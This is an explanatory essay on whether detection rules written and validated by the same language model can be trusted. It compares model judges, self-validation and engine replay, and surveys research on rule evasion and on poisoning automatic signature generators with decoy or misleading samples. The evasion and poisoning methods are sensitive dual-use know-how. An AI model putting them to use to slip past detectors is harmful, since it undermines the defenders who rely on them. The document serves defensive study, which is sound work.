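# Can detection rules written and checked by the same language model be trusted?

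## What a detection rule is and how a language model writes and checks one

A detection rule, or signature, is a written pattern that makes a security program raise an alert when network traffic, a file or a log entry matches it. Rules catch attacks that somebody has already seen. An analyst studies the attack, identifies what is distinctive about it, and describes that in a language the program can read. Public collections of rules grow quickly. In *RULEAUTOPILOT*, Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu (2026) count 13,645 rules that one collection, Emerging Threats Open, published over two years.

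Writing detection rules requires knowledge of both the attack and the rule language. In the last few years, researchers have given this job to large language models, AI systems that produce text and code on request. Often a model does some of the checking too, and the result is a rule with a report that it passed. Such a rule can be called "validated" whether the model only reread and approved its own work or a detection engine ran the rule on hundreds of harmless recordings without a single alert.

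### How a rule matches

Snort and Suricata are open-source engines that compare network traffic with a set of rules. Suricata's *Rules Format* divides a rule into three parts: an action (what the engine does on a match), a header (the protocol, addresses, ports and direction the rule applies to) and a list of options that define what the rule detects.

Ur Rehman and colleagues give an example rule from Emerging Threats Open that targets malware known as Diezen or Sakabota. Malware often has to contact a server that its operator controls. To find that server, the infected machine sends the server's name to the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's address book, and the rule detects this query.

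| Part of the rule | Effect |
|---|---|
| `alert` | The engine raises an alert; `drop` would also block the packet |
| `dns` | Only DNS traffic counts |
| `$HOME_NET any -> any any` | The traffic must leave the monitored network, from any port, for any address and port |
| `msg` | The text the analyst sees |
| `dns.query` | Limits the search to the name inside a DNS request |
| `content:"antivirus-update.top"` | The characters that must appear there |
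| `nocase`, `endswith` | Capital letters make no difference, and the name must end with these characters |
| `classtype`, `sid`, `rev`, `metadata` | Labels for sorting and upkeep, with no bearing on the match |

Small choices in these fields strongly affect what the rule matches. Each site sets its own value for the `$HOME_NET` variable, so the same rule text covers different machines at different sites. The `dns.query` field covers requests but not responses, according to Suricata's *DNS Keywords*. The Diezen rule also doesn't require a dot before the domain name, so it could match longer, unrelated names with the same ending. Suricata's *Transformations* describes a keyword, `dotprefix`, that prevents this while still matching the domain and everything under it. The omission hardly matters here because the string is so distinctive.

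A missing dot caused false positives in another Emerging Threats rule. Anergos13 asked about a run of odd alerts in the user forum thread *Suricata rule 1:2025146 ET DNS Query for Suspicious Domain*, and a reply quoted a complaint from the rule's own page. According to the complaint, the pattern lacked its leading dot, so it fired on any name that ended in the same few letters and produced more than 30 false positives an hour. The corrected version is dated six days after the original. This is a small case, but the faulty rule had loaded and run without trouble, and a syntax check could not have found the fault because it depended on what else existed on the network.

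YARA rules do the same work for files and for the memory of running programs. According to YARA's documentation, a rule usually defines named strings, which can be text, raw bytes with wildcards, or regular expressions, and then gives a true-or-false condition over them, such as `($a or $b) and ($c or $d)`. A rule with well-chosen strings can still be wrong if its condition uses `or` where it needs `and`.

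Sigma rules are detection rules for logs. SigmaHQ, the project behind the format, offers more than 3,000 of them, and a converter translates each one into the query language of whatever log system a company runs. According to *Sigma Rules*, a guide from the security company Sekoia.io, the detection part of a rule pairs field names with values and joins the pairs in a condition. Many Sigma rules apply to a log source called `process_creation`, but Velociraptor's *Detection Engineering* (2024) points out that the format does not specify which log that is. It could be event 1 from Sysmon, a Windows monitoring tool, event 4688 from the Windows security log, or the records of some other product. A correctly written Sigma rule can therefore match nothing at a site that maps its fields differently.

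### Misses, false alarms and the width of a rule

A rule misses an attack when it fails to fire on it, and raises a false alarm when it fires on harmless activity. Recall is the share of real attacks on which the rule fires, and precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks. The false positive rate is the share of benign items on which the rule fires, which is hard to interpret without knowing what the items are. Ur Rehman and colleagues, for instance, use whole traffic captures as the items, so a benign capture with one false alert counts the same as one with fifty.

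In a hypothetical example, a team tests a narrow rule and a broad rule on a full day's traffic of 10,000 web requests, 100 of which are attacks.

| | Narrow rule | Broad rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attack requests with an alert | 60 | 95 |
| Attack requests missed | 40 | 5 |
| Benign requests with an alert | 9 | 396 |
| Benign requests without an alert | 9,891 | 9,504 |
| Recall | 60% | 95% |
| Precision | 87% | 19% |
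| False positive rate, per request | 0.09% | 4% |

Neither rule is simply better. Ur Rehman and colleagues describe the long-standing trade-off, which is that broad rules produce false positives and narrow ones miss variants of the same behaviour. They also show an extreme case of broad rules, using a simple script that involved no model. The script wrote a rule for every domain name, web path or similar indicator it found in a malware capture, about 31 rules per capture. Measured against the flows (single network connections) that the expert-written rules flag, it reached a recall of 0.809 and a precision of 0.130. High recall is easy to achieve when false alarms don't matter, so any check that tests only whether a rule fires will score such broad rules well.

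### From draft to accepted rule

Systems that write detection rules with a language model follow the same general outline, though many leave out parts of it. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 11 such systems and then built their own with the common features. The input is a description or record of the attack, such as a vulnerability description, a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates the flaw), a traffic capture, or a threat report. A prompt tells the model to act as an expert rule writer, often with a few finished rules as examples, and the model then drafts a rule.

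The next step is the syntax check, in which the real engine tries to load the draft. This step catches common errors such as invented keywords, missing identification numbers and misplaced fields. In one of the test networks that Di Filippo and colleagues used, only 21.74% of the rules from Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's open-weight model, were valid on the first attempt. After a repair loop returned the engine's error messages to the model, its rules loaded more often than any other model's. Stronger models make fewer syntax errors but still make some. Of the rules that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote for Ur Rehman and colleagues, 85.4% loaded without repair.

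A rule that loads may still detect nothing, so the better-equipped systems also run it. *GRIDAI* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a full loop of writing and testing rules for web attacks. The model extracts the type and method of the attack from a recorded request, then writes several candidate rules. Suricata checks the format of each candidate and runs it on the recording. If no well-formed candidate fires, the model receives the errors and tries again, and after a set number of failures the process starts over. If any candidates fire, the model picks the one it rates most effective.

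A candidate rule that fired on every web request would pass both engine checks in this loop, because the drafting stage includes no harmless traffic. Only the model's own preference could keep such a rule out. Li and colleagues ran the finished rule set on more than 18,000 benign samples, but they did this to evaluate the system, not to decide whether to accept each new rule. GRIDAI tests repairs more strictly. When the model widens an old rule to cover a new variant, the revised rule must fire on both the new sample and a stored example of the old attack.

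RuleAutoPilot, the system of Ur Rehman and colleagues, adds the missing gate. It applies three checks in a fixed order, and a rule that fails one of them goes to repair with a record of what went wrong:

1. Suricata loads the rule.
2. Suricata replays the malware capture from which the model wrote the rule, and the rule must fire.
3. Suricata replays a collection of benign captures, and the rule must not fire.

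Replaying the malware capture provides weaker evidence than it sounds, because a recording of malware at work is mostly background traffic such as name lookups, update checks and clock synchronisation. Only 5.3% of the 131,787 flows in the authors' malware captures triggered any Emerging Threats rule. A new rule could match one of the other flows and count as a success, and the authors acknowledge that a trigger does not prove the matched flow malicious. The benign replay guards against these accidental matches only when the same background traffic also appears in the harmless collection.

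The system gives the model different feedback for each type of failure. After a syntax error, it sends the parser's message and some guidance on that class of error. After a false alarm, it sends the harmless flows that triggered the rule and the malware flows that the rule matched, so that the model can narrow the rule while still matching the malware. A program fixes some faults without the model, such as by swapping the source and destination when they are reversed. Every repaired rule goes through the whole sequence of checks again, since a change that prevents a false alarm can also stop the rule from detecting the malware. The system discards the rule after three failed attempts.

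Acceptance means that a rule has passed whichever checks the loop contains. Each round of repair fits the rule to the recordings used to test it, so a rule revised until it stops firing on one benign collection may still fire on others. Estimating how it behaves elsewhere requires data that the loop has never used. Ur Rehman and colleagues therefore measure false positives on benign captures kept separate from those used in the loop.

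### How far each check depends on the writer

The table ranks the checks by how much the verdict depends on the model that wrote the rule, from most to least.

| Check | Source of the test material | Source of the verdict | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer's stated confidence | None | The writing model | The model finds its own rule plausible |
| Model judge | None, or a reference rule | A language model | The rule reads well, or resembles the reference |
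| Model-written tests | A language model | An engine or a model | The rule fits a model's idea of the attack |
| Engine run on the source sample | The recording behind the rule | An engine | The rule loads and fires on that recording |
| Benign replay | Recorded harmless data | An engine | The rule is quiet on that data |
| Held-out data | Recordings new to both writer and repair step | An engine | The rule works on cases that did not shape it |
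| Human review | The reviewer's knowledge and tools | A person | Someone with outside knowledge accepts the rule |

A check can be independent of the model and still be weak. A syntax check doesn't rely on the model's judgment, but it establishes only that the engine can read the rule. A benign replay is just as independent, but a rule that never fires would pass it, so it must be paired with a run on an attack. The order of the table's last rows is also less firm than it looks, because the value of a review depends on how the reviewer works. A reviewer who starts from the traffic brings new information, but one who reads the rule next to the model's explanation of it, late in a long shift, may add little.

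Present evidence gives some reason to distrust language models as judges of detection rules. Di Filippo and colleagues held a tournament in which a judge model compared rules from different writers in pairs, with 11 sampled rules from each writer per match, and chose the better one each time. The judge ranked DeepSeek-R1 70B, an open-weight Chinese model, first, as did a separate score computed from syntax errors, corrections, rule length and similar counts. The judge also marked down the vague rules of the smallest models. But most of the writers ranked close together, and two other judge models gave similar results. The rules may have been of similar quality, but Di Filippo and colleagues take the close results as a sign that judging Snort rules is hard for a language model. We can't tell which explanation is right without running the rules on traffic.

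Ur Rehman and colleagues object more broadly to scoring a generated rule by its similarity to a reference rule. Several published systems do this with either a model judge or BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. A rule can score well and still fail to load, miss the attack it was written for, or flag harmless traffic. A difference as small as the missing dot in the Emerging Threats rule would barely change the score.

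In self-validation, the model that wrote a rule, or a closely related model, also judges the rule or supplies the tests for it. "The same model validated the rule" can therefore mean that the model gave a confidence score, that it was prompted again to look for faults, or that the rule fired on a set of attacks the model invented. These are different kinds of evidence, so readers have to find out which of them the phrase covers.

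Most real systems mix the kinds. In GRIDAI, the model first decides whether a sample that no existing rule catches is a new attack or a variant of an old one. The engine then determines whether a candidate rule fires, and the model decides which candidate to keep. RuleAutoPilot leaves the final verdicts to the engine, but the model still chooses which flows deserve a rule, and no later check can catch its failure to write one. On 200 malware captures, the system, running on OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, produced no rules for 42, in 34 cases because the model had labeled every flow as background.

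Di Filippo and colleagues list a syntax checker for five of the 11 systems in their review and none for the other six. They place GRIDAI among the six, but Li and colleagues describe an engine format check on every candidate rule, so the corrected count is six systems with a checker and five without. Only FALCON, which turns threat reports into rules, had human feedback, even though the ten specialists whom Di Filippo and colleagues consulted judged only 37.5% of a sample of syntactically valid rules fit to use. The comparison has columns for syntax checkers and automatic correctors but none for runs on attack recordings or harmless traffic, so it doesn't show how many of the 11 systems tested whether a rule fires.

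## Why rules miss slightly changed attacks

A rule can fire on its source sample and still miss a variant, meaning a changed form of the attack that has the same effect. An evasion is an attack that succeeds without matching the rule meant to detect it. In *You Cannot Escape Me*, Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023) use the word whether the attacker dodges the rule on purpose or just happens to type a command a little differently from what the rule's author expected.

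Attacks evade rules for two basic reasons. The monitoring program may reconstruct the data differently from the machine under attack, so the rule's pattern never appears in the text the program searches. Or the program may have the right data, but the rule describes one way of writing the attack instead of what every version of the attack has to do.

### The monitor and its target can see different data

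A network monitor reads copies of packets as they pass and must infer from them what the receiving machine will do. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that the packets don't hold enough information for this. The monitor usually runs on a separate computer, often at a different point in the network, so it can't determine whether a packet will reach its destination or whether the destination will accept it. Operating systems also handle unusual packets in different ways, so two servers can end up with different data from the same traffic.

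A monitor may accept data that the target discards, which adds extra characters to the text it searches, or discard data that the target accepts, which leaves gaps. Either way, a rule may miss a string that the target received whole. Making the monitor stricter doesn't solve the problem, because it then discards more of what the target accepts. Ptacek and Newsham listed nine ambiguities that a monitor can resolve only with outside information, such as the target's operating system or the layout of the network.

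Ptacek and Newsham tested the argument on four popular products. All four detected a well-known attack on web servers when it arrived in ordinary packets. The researchers then sent the same attack string in many unusual packet sequences to a real machine, which printed whatever it received. If the machine printed the complete string and the product raised no alert, the product had missed an attack that reached its target. In one class of tests, which covered how the products reassemble divided packets, no product raised an alert in any test that the researchers could run on it. They concluded that a skilled attacker could completely elude all four.

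The target only printed text, so the tests could confirm that an attack was delivered but not that it broke in. The authors warned against treating the number of failed tests as a score, since one bug could cause many failures. They had access to one product, NetRanger, only through another organisation's installation, so they could not run many of the tests on it.

Rewording the rule would not have helped any of these products, because the rule already specified the correct string. The fix belongs in the engine, and by 2004 Snort had components that decoded protocols and reassembled packets. Rules depend on how well the engine does this, whether a person or a language model writes them.

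### A rule can describe the sample instead of the attack

*Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, by Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006), illustrates the other cause with a toy program that copies a web address into a space that holds four characters. Any longer address overflows the space. The sample attack uses a run of the letter A. A rule that looks for those letters detects the sample but misses the same attack with other letters. A rule that counts the characters detects both, because the overflow depends only on the address's length.

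In *Testing Network-based Intrusion Detection Signatures Using Mutant Exploits*, Vigna, Robertson and Balzarotti (2004) cite an earlier suggestion that a signature should include only the events an attack needs to succeed. They add that this isn't always possible.

Rules miss slightly changed attacks partly for practical reasons. Vendors have to publish a signature quickly when a new attack becomes known, and Vigna and colleagues suspect that this pressure leads to signatures for one well-known exploit. Uetz and colleagues note that a rule's author may not foresee every variation, and that a rule covering all of them could become too complex or too slow to run. The method itself is also limited. In *Semantics-Aware Malware Detection*, Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues describe pattern matching on programs as purely syntactic, meaning that it compares the text of the instructions and ignores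 what they do.

### What happened when researchers changed the attacks

Vigna and colleagues measured the combined effect of both causes on Snort and on RealSecure, a leading commercial product that Ptacek and Newsham had tested in an earlier version. With all signatures switched on, both products detected all ten of the public exploits they started from. A program then generated variants by combining changes to the network packets, the application's protocol and the exploit itself, and launched them at machines with the vulnerable software installed.

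The researchers used an oracle, a check that doesn't depend on the detector, to find out whether each variant had worked. Usually the exploit left a visible sign on the target, such as a new file, and the oracle looked for it. They removed the failed variants from the results because a detector that ignores a broken attack hasn't missed anything.

For six of the ten exploits, the program found a working variant that Snort missed, and for nine it found one that RealSecure missed. It stopped at its first success each time, so these counts don't show what share of variants would get through. The 60% and 90% success rates also aren't good estimates for signatures in general, because the researchers chose the exploits partly for how much they could vary them. The experiment didn't cover false alarms.

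The testing company NSS had recently tested similar versions of the two products by hand, using many of the same techniques, and found both quite resistant to evasion. Vigna and colleagues attribute the difference to automation. Their program could try about a hundred variants of some exploits and several hundred thousand of others, far more than a person would try. A detector that catches a short list of hand-picked variants can therefore still miss others that a systematic search would find.

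Christodorescu and Jha (2004), in *Testing Malware Detectors*, ran a comparable experiment on files. They took eight Visual Basic viruses, each detected by three commercial virus scanners, and generated between 31 and 5,592 variants of each. The changes were of four kinds: renaming, reordering, adding code that does nothing, and encoding parts of the program. The evidence that the variants still worked is weaker than an oracle would provide, because the study relied on changes designed to preserve a program's behaviour.

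They also inferred, from the scanners' output alone, which part of each virus a signature relied on. For four of the viruses, each cell in the table gives the share of the virus's text that the signature covered, then the share of variants that the scanner missed.

| Virus | Norton AntiVirus | Sophos Antivirus | McAfee Virus Scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna Kournikova | 3%; missed 12% | 41%; missed 12% | 100%; missed 75% |
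| Melissa | 100%; missed 87% | 100%; missed 100% | 23%; missed 5% |
| Lucky2 | 6%; missed 85% | 100%; missed 100% | 22%; missed 53% |
| Yovp | 7%; missed 56% | 100%; missed 100% | 20%; missed 38% |

The five signatures that covered a whole virus missed between 75% and 100% of its variants. They are extreme cases of overfitting, which means writing a rule around incidental features of the source sample. Short signatures can also miss variants, because detection depends on whether the part they match stays the same when the virus is changed. Norton's signature for Lucky2 was a single statement, and the scanner still missed 85% of the variants.

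The same dependence on text that made the scanner miss working viruses can also cause false alarms. While Christodorescu and Jha were editing their paper, the antivirus program on one author's computer mistook the section that quoted the signatures for an infected file and quarantined it.

These products are two decades old. Uetz and colleagues studied more recent rules, taking all 292 Sigma rules for Windows process creation that were in the public collection in February 2021. A process creation event records a newly started program and its command line. Rules for these events were the most common type, at 41% of the collection. For each rule, the researchers tried to run the malicious command on a Windows 10 machine, confirmed in the event log that it had run, and checked whether the rule fired. If it did, they looked for another command line that performed exactly the same action without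 triggering that rule or any additional one.

They fully evaded 110 of the rules (38%) and partly evaded another 19 (7%), each of which contained several alternative patterns, only some of which they could get around. For 51 more, they thought an evasion might exist but couldn't confirm one, mostly because they lacked the malware concerned or because the analysis would have taken too long. The combined figure of 44% is therefore a minimum. All the evasions used five simple types of change to the command line: insertion, substitution, omission, reordering and recoding.

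This result helps separate the two causes. The operating system itself supplies these events, and it needs a program's real name to start it, so there is much less room than on a network for the monitor and the target to interpret the same input differently. Almost half the rules failed anyway, so most of the problem must lie in how the rules describe the attack.

### Building the rule from the vulnerability

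If rules miss slightly changed attacks because they describe one exploit, they could instead describe the vulnerability, the flaw that the exploit uses. Most automatic signature generators of the early 2000s looked for patterns shared by attack samples, but Brumley and colleagues analysed the vulnerable program.

Their definition starts from a program P and a condition c, which states what counts as unsafe, such as writing outside the memory set aside for some data. The vulnerability then corresponds to a set of inputs:

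L(P, c) = { x : running P on input x satisfies c }

A perfect signature matches every input in this set and no others, without running the program. An exploit-based signature has no such standard, so its author can only measure its errors on the available test cases.

To build a signature, the system needs the program (the compiled version is enough), one working exploit, a record of the instructions the program executed while processing that exploit, and the condition c. The system follows the program from where it reads the input to where it goes wrong, and collects the requirements an input must meet to reach the point of failure. These requirements become the signature.

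A signature's format limits its accuracy. A signature that is itself a small program can describe the set of exploiting inputs exactly, but it may never finish checking an input. Checking a list of logical constraints always finishes, but the list has to approximate loops. A regular expression is fast, and detection engines already use them, but it can't verify a checksum or compare two fields of a message. Brumley and colleagues show that only a full program can avoid both misses and false alarms in every case. For the simpler formats, they chose to accept misses rather than false alarms.

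They tested the method on two real flaws, one in the small web server ATPhttpd and one in BIND, a widely used DNS server. In each case the system wrote a regular expression from a single exploit. This took little more than a second for the web server. The BIND signature raised no false alarms on 1,000,000 DNS requests from a busy server.

Both signatures cover only the path through the program that the sample exploit took. Brumley and colleagues state that their web server signature will catch all variants, but they also describe two types of request that can exploit the flaw, and the signature covers only the type in the sample. So even a signature built from the vulnerability can still depend on the sample. The remedy is to analyse every path to the flaw, but they managed this only for toy examples because the real programs relied on library functions with several thousand blocks of code.

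Naraine (2006), in *Academics Create Automatic Signature Generation Prototype*, called the work highly theoretical and unproven in real-world conditions. Some years later, Caballero, Liang and colleagues, including one of the original authors, found that generated signatures still had limited coverage and that small variations often evaded them. Their method aimed to cover more of the paths to a flaw.

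People who write rules by hand also target the vulnerability when they can. One Snort rule from the security team Cisco Talos detects an attack on a mail security product by checking whether the username field runs for 450 characters without ending, whatever those characters are. The rule is short because the flaw is simple and the field is easy to find.

Other flaws take far more work to cover. A rule writer at Cisco Talos once had to explain why a single vulnerability had taken 114 rules when a competitor had used one. One rule could have detected the basic attack, but the same data also appeared in ordinary printing and file transfers. The 114 rules covered the different ways of reaching the vulnerable field so that they would detect attacks without flagging normal traffic. The rule language can also be an obstacle. Another writer at Cisco Talos turned first to a compiled rule, which is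 a small program, for a flaw that depended on whether a packet held more data than it declared, because the check required a calculation.

These signatures didn't replace ordinary rules partly because the analysis is difficult and takes a lot of resources. A more basic reason is that many detection rules have no vulnerability to describe. The Diezen rule matches a domain name that malware contacts, and the DNS software that handles the request is working properly. Many Sigma rules match commands that work as intended but can be misused by an attacker. With no set of unsafe inputs to describe, the rule's author has to judge which features of the activity an attacker can't easily change.

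### The case for narrow rules

These experiments show what happens when an attacker tries to evade a rule, but not how often attackers try. An attacker who reuses a known tool unchanged will still trigger a rule written for that tool, and the alert will usually identify the attack. Malware authors also reuse a good deal of code. Christodorescu and Jha mention the Sobig worm of 2003, which went through six versions, each a small revision of the one before. A rule that matched an unchanged part of the worm would have kept working, while one that matched the whole file would have failed at the first revision.

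Specific rules are also easier to trust when they fire. In a guide to choosing rules, Cisco Talos explains that an alert from a rule for the exploit used by the Conficker worm almost guarantees that an attack is under way, while a deliberately broad rule for a class of web attacks is fairly likely to raise false alarms. But the Conficker rule is specific because the flaw can only be exploited under a very particular set of conditions, so it doesn't miss more attacks as a result, as a rule fitted to one sample would.

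Rules also needn't work alone. Uetz and colleagues built AMIDES, a second layer that runs alongside the ordinary rules and looks for events that resemble a rule without matching it. Its classifier learns what harmless activity looks like from two weeks of an organisation's normal events, and what attacks look like from the text of the Sigma rules, so nobody has to collect attack samples. When an event looks more like the rules than like normal activity, AMIDES raises an alert and lists the rules that the attacker may have evaded.

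The researchers tested AMIDES on the next two weeks of events from the same network, which had more than 50,000 users, together with 512 evasions they had written for the Sigma study. AMIDES caught 70% of the evasions and raised no false alerts, even though harmless events outnumbered evasions by about 145,000 to one. In a shorter article under the same title, Hackländer-Jansen, Herzog and Uetz (2024) report that the evaded rule came first in the list for 63% of the detected evasions and in the top ten for 95%.

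This result is strong against small changes to a command line, but the same team wrote the evasions and built the detector. *Catch Me If You Can* (Shoaib, Muthusamy and colleagues, 2026) presents SPECTRA, which automatically generates evasions that achieve the same effect through different system tools. The paper reports that SPECTRA evaded 72.9% of the Windows process-creation rules, compared with 37.6% for the AMIDES evasions, and that the leading evasion detector caught only 22.7% of SPECTRA's output. Checking for resemblance to a rule's text therefore helps only when the attacker stays close to that text.

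### Why the source sample can't reveal the problem

In the toy example, the rule that looks for the letter A and the rule that counts characters both fire on the source sample, so testing on that sample doesn't show which one detects the attack in general and which detects only a single copy of it. Repeating the test or running it in a better engine doesn't change this.

In the Sigma study, Uetz and colleagues found 12 broken rules that failed to detect what their authors intended. Running the rules on the original attack should expose such faults. But that test would have passed all 129 rules that the researchers then evaded, since each had fired on the original command.

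Replaying benign traffic doesn't test whether a rule catches changed attacks, and it may make rules more likely to miss them, since a loop that rejects rules for false alarms tends to favour narrow ones. A rule that matched one arbitrary string found only in the malware capture would pass all three of RuleAutoPilot's checks. GRIDAI's extra test of widened rules helps only once someone has supplied a variant that the old rule missed. Replaying a recording also leaves out the target machine, so it can't show whether the detection engine and the target would interpret the traffic differently.

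A single capture doesn't show which of its features the attack needs, so a language model that writes a rule from one capture has the same problem a person would. The model may do better if its input also describes the vulnerability. Still, the older experiments suggest that many model-written rules that fire on their source sample will miss working variants of the same attack. Testing a rule on that sample won't show whether it is one of them.

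## What earlier automatic rule writers got wrong

To avoid relying on a single capture, a rule writer can compare several, keep what they share, and remove whatever also appears in harmless traffic. In the early 2000s, researchers built programs that wrote signatures this way and tested them on benign data, which makes these programs the closest precedent for today's language-model systems.

Earlier automatic rule writers were built mainly to stop worms, programs that spread by themselves from one vulnerable machine to the next. Analysts usually needed hours or days to write a signature for a new worm, and by then it could have infected much of the internet.

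Honeycomb, which Kreibich and Crowcroft presented in 2003, was an early automatic rule writer. It collected traffic with a honeypot, a decoy machine that no legitimate user has a reason to contact. According to Song's *Primer on Internet Worms (I)*, it then looked for the longest string that the samples had in common. Kim and Karp pointed out in *Autograph* (2004) that Honeycomb's designers had evaluated it on the assumption that everything reaching the honeypot was suspicious, even though an attacker could deliberately send harmless traffic there.

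### From samples to a signature

Kim and Karp's own system, Autograph, works on all the traffic entering a network:

1. It treats any outside machine that tries to reach too many unused addresses as a scanner, and saves that machine's later connections in a suspicious pool.
2. It cuts each saved connection into blocks. The content determines where the cuts fall, so an inserted byte changes only the blocks near it.
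3. It counts how many suspicious connections contain each block, and drops blocks that come from only one source.
4. It makes the most common block a signature, sets aside the connections that this block matches, and repeats until the signatures cover a chosen share of the pool.
5. During selection it skips any string on a list of text common in harmless traffic, which an administrator compiles by inspecting early results.

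Kim and Karp tried this on 24 hours of web traffic at a research laboratory, with the list of harmless strings switched off. When they set coverage between 90% and 94.8%, the signatures caught every worm connection and raised no false alarms. But about 5% of the suspicious pool was harmless, and at higher settings Autograph started making signatures from the standard text at the end of web requests.

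The perfect score came from testing the signatures on the same day's traffic they were generated from. It shows that a good setting existed for that day, but not that an administrator could have chosen it in advance. Kim and Karp acknowledged this and called for tests on more varied traffic.

They also lacked a reliable way to tell which connections were worms. They used the signatures supplied with Bro, another detection system, but some of Autograph's apparent false alarms were real worm connections that Bro's signatures had missed. Ur Rehman and colleagues can run into the same problem, because they score model-written rules by how closely their alerts match those of expert-written rules.

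Autograph needs one fairly long string that stays the same in every copy of a worm. Newsome, Karp and Song designed Polygraph (2005) for worms that change most of their bytes each time they spread. They studied more than fifteen software flaws and found that attacks on nearly all of them must include some fixed content, such as a protocol keyword or part of a memory address. These fragments are often too short or too common to serve as signatures on their own, so Polygraph combines them.

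Polygraph extracts every string of at least two bytes that enough of the suspicious samples share, then builds three types of signature from them. A conjunction signature requires all the strings in any order, and a token-subsequence signature requires them in a fixed order. A Bayes signature scores each string by how much more often it appears in the suspicious samples than in benign traffic, and fires when the total passes a threshold. Polygraph can keep common strings because a string found in most web requests can still narrow a rule when it appears alongside a rare one.

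The table gives results for one web server exploit. The benign test traffic covered ten days and 125,301 connections. The counts are calculated from the published rates.

| Signature | False positive rate, per connection | Benign connections with an alert |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% | About 116,000 |
| Best single string | 0.008% | 10 |
| All shared strings, any order | 0.0024% | 3 |
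| All shared strings, fixed order | 0.0008% | 1 |

The longest shared string was the protocol version label in an ordinary web request. Honeycomb's method would have picked it and flagged almost everything.

Polygraph's test of false alarms was better than Autograph's because the test traffic was recorded after the 45,111 benign connections used for training. The attacks were less independent, because they were simulated copies of the same exploit with random values in every byte that could change.

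Polygraph's signatures caught all the other copies when it had three or more samples to work from, but missed every one when it had only two. The signatures made from two samples failed because they included strings that the samples shared by chance. By a rough calculation, two samples with 900 random bytes each will share about a dozen two-byte strings by chance, but with a third sample, no such string will usually appear in all three.

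Collecting more samples takes time, though. In Kim and Karp's simulation of a worm outbreak, a typical monitor working alone needed more than 9,000 seconds to collect five samples, and by then the worm had infected over a quarter of the vulnerable machines. With 63 monitors running, the fastest had five samples before 4,000 seconds, when fewer than 1% of the vulnerable machines were infected.

### When every sample shares an incidental string

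Extra samples help remove strings shared by coincidence, but not strings shared for other reasons unrelated to the attack. Generators that work on files have the same problem. *Automatic Attack Signature Generation* (Kaur, 2013) describes Hancock, which looks for byte strings that match many variants of a malware family and are very unlikely to appear in harmless programs. yarGen, which writes YARA rules, also keeps strings from malware files and removes those known to appear in harmless software.

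Suppose such a generator receives three samples of one malware family and 10,000 harmless files. One developer built all three samples on the same computer, and the compiler left the project folder's path in each.

| String | Malware samples containing it | Harmless files containing it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard notice found in Windows programs | 3 of 3 | 9,800 | Discard as common |
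| Address of the malware's server | 1 of 3 | 0 | Discard as not shared |
| Command that the malware sends to its server | 3 of 3 | 0 | Keep |
| Path of the developer's project folder | 3 of 3 | 0 | Keep |

The generator writes a rule that requires both remaining strings. The rule fires on all three samples and on none of the harmless files. After the developer buys a new computer, the next version of the malware behaves exactly as before but contains a different path, so the rule misses it. Requiring either string instead of both would catch the new version, but might also flag a harmless program that the developer had built in the old folder.

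The command and the path have identical counts, so counting can't separate them. A single sample built on a different computer would, but a hundred more from the same computer wouldn't, so the variety of the samples matters as well as their number. Autograph partly guards against this problem by requiring that a block come from more than one source.

### When the attacker supplies the samples

In the toy example, the developer left the path in the files by accident. But attackers make the samples these generators learn from, so they can also mislead a generator deliberately.

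One way to mislead an automatic rule writer is to add decoys, traffic that looks like an attack but isn't one, to the suspicious pool. Newsome and colleagues had reported that Polygraph could cope with a pool that was 80% ordinary, harmless noise. Perdisci, Dagon and colleagues (2006), in *Misleading Worm Signature Generators Using Deliberate Noise Injection*, tested it with noise designed to mislead it. Polygraph's software wasn't public, so they wrote their own version from the published description.

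Perdisci and colleagues ran two groups of tests with different decoys. When the pool held one decoy for each real attack, or 50% noise, Polygraph produced no useful signature of any type in 44.4% of the runs in one group and 20% in the other. With two decoys per attack, the figures rose to 62.2% and 85%. In these tests, their claim that 50% noise could defeat Polygraph most of the time held consistently only for conjunction and Bayes signatures taken separately. The figures for all three types together are a fairer measure, because Polygraph's designers recommend generating all three and using the best.

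Running each sample against the vulnerable software and accepting only those that compromise it would keep decoys out, but it wouldn't be enough to protect the signature. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006), published by the same three researchers a year after Polygraph, describes attacks in which every sample is genuine and correctly labeled, but the attacker has added features that the attack doesn't need. A generator that requires everything the samples share will include those features in its signature, and later attacks can evade it by leaving them out.

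The researchers modelled the effect on a worm that could infect a million machines. Their assumptions favoured the defence, including that each new signature reached every machine instantly. When the worm varied its bytes but didn't try to mislead the generator, it infected 4,990 machines, about 0.5%, before a correct signature stopped it. When it used misleading features, it infected as many as 330,000, or 33%.

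The damage depended partly on how many strings the signature required. In one setting, after 100 samples, Polygraph's conjunction signatures missed 70% of attacks, while those from Hamsa, a later system, missed 5%. Hamsa stops adding strings once a signature raises few enough false alarms on benign traffic, so its signatures include fewer incidental strings. But in *LISABETH*, Cavallaro, Lanzi and colleagues reported a new attack on Hamsa and proposed another design to resist it.

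Misleading samples can also produce signatures that block harmless traffic. In one test by Perdisci and colleagues, with one decoy per attack, the strictest Bayes signature that still caught the worm also matched 11.74% of the benign connections in the training pool. Any stricter threshold missed every copy of the worm. Newsome and colleagues found by analysis that an attacker using only genuine attacks could force the same choice between missing the worm and blocking legitimate traffic, and could pick which kind of legitimate request the signature would block. More samples wouldn't improve such a signature.

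Chung and Mok called this sort of attack an allergy attack, after the way an immune system can react to something harmless. *Paper 4* (2007), a reader's note on their work, explains that many generators use one method to detect an attack and another to write the signature, which can let attackers fool them. It adds that generators are easier to fool when they ignore the context of an attack, such as the steps leading up to it.

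Attackers can target the benign pool too. If an attacker adds harmless traffic containing the strings that an attack needs, a correct signature will seem to cause false alarms, and the generator may reject it. *Polygraph* suggests using old traffic, recorded before the attacker could have known which strings to plant. *Paragraph*, by the same researchers, shows that this defence is limited because a patient attacker can plant incidental strings before having any flaw to exploit. Old recordings may also lack content that has since become common.

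### The errors any such learner must make

A better design might have avoided some of these attacks. In *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008) examined what an attacker could do to any system that learns signatures by extracting patterns from samples.

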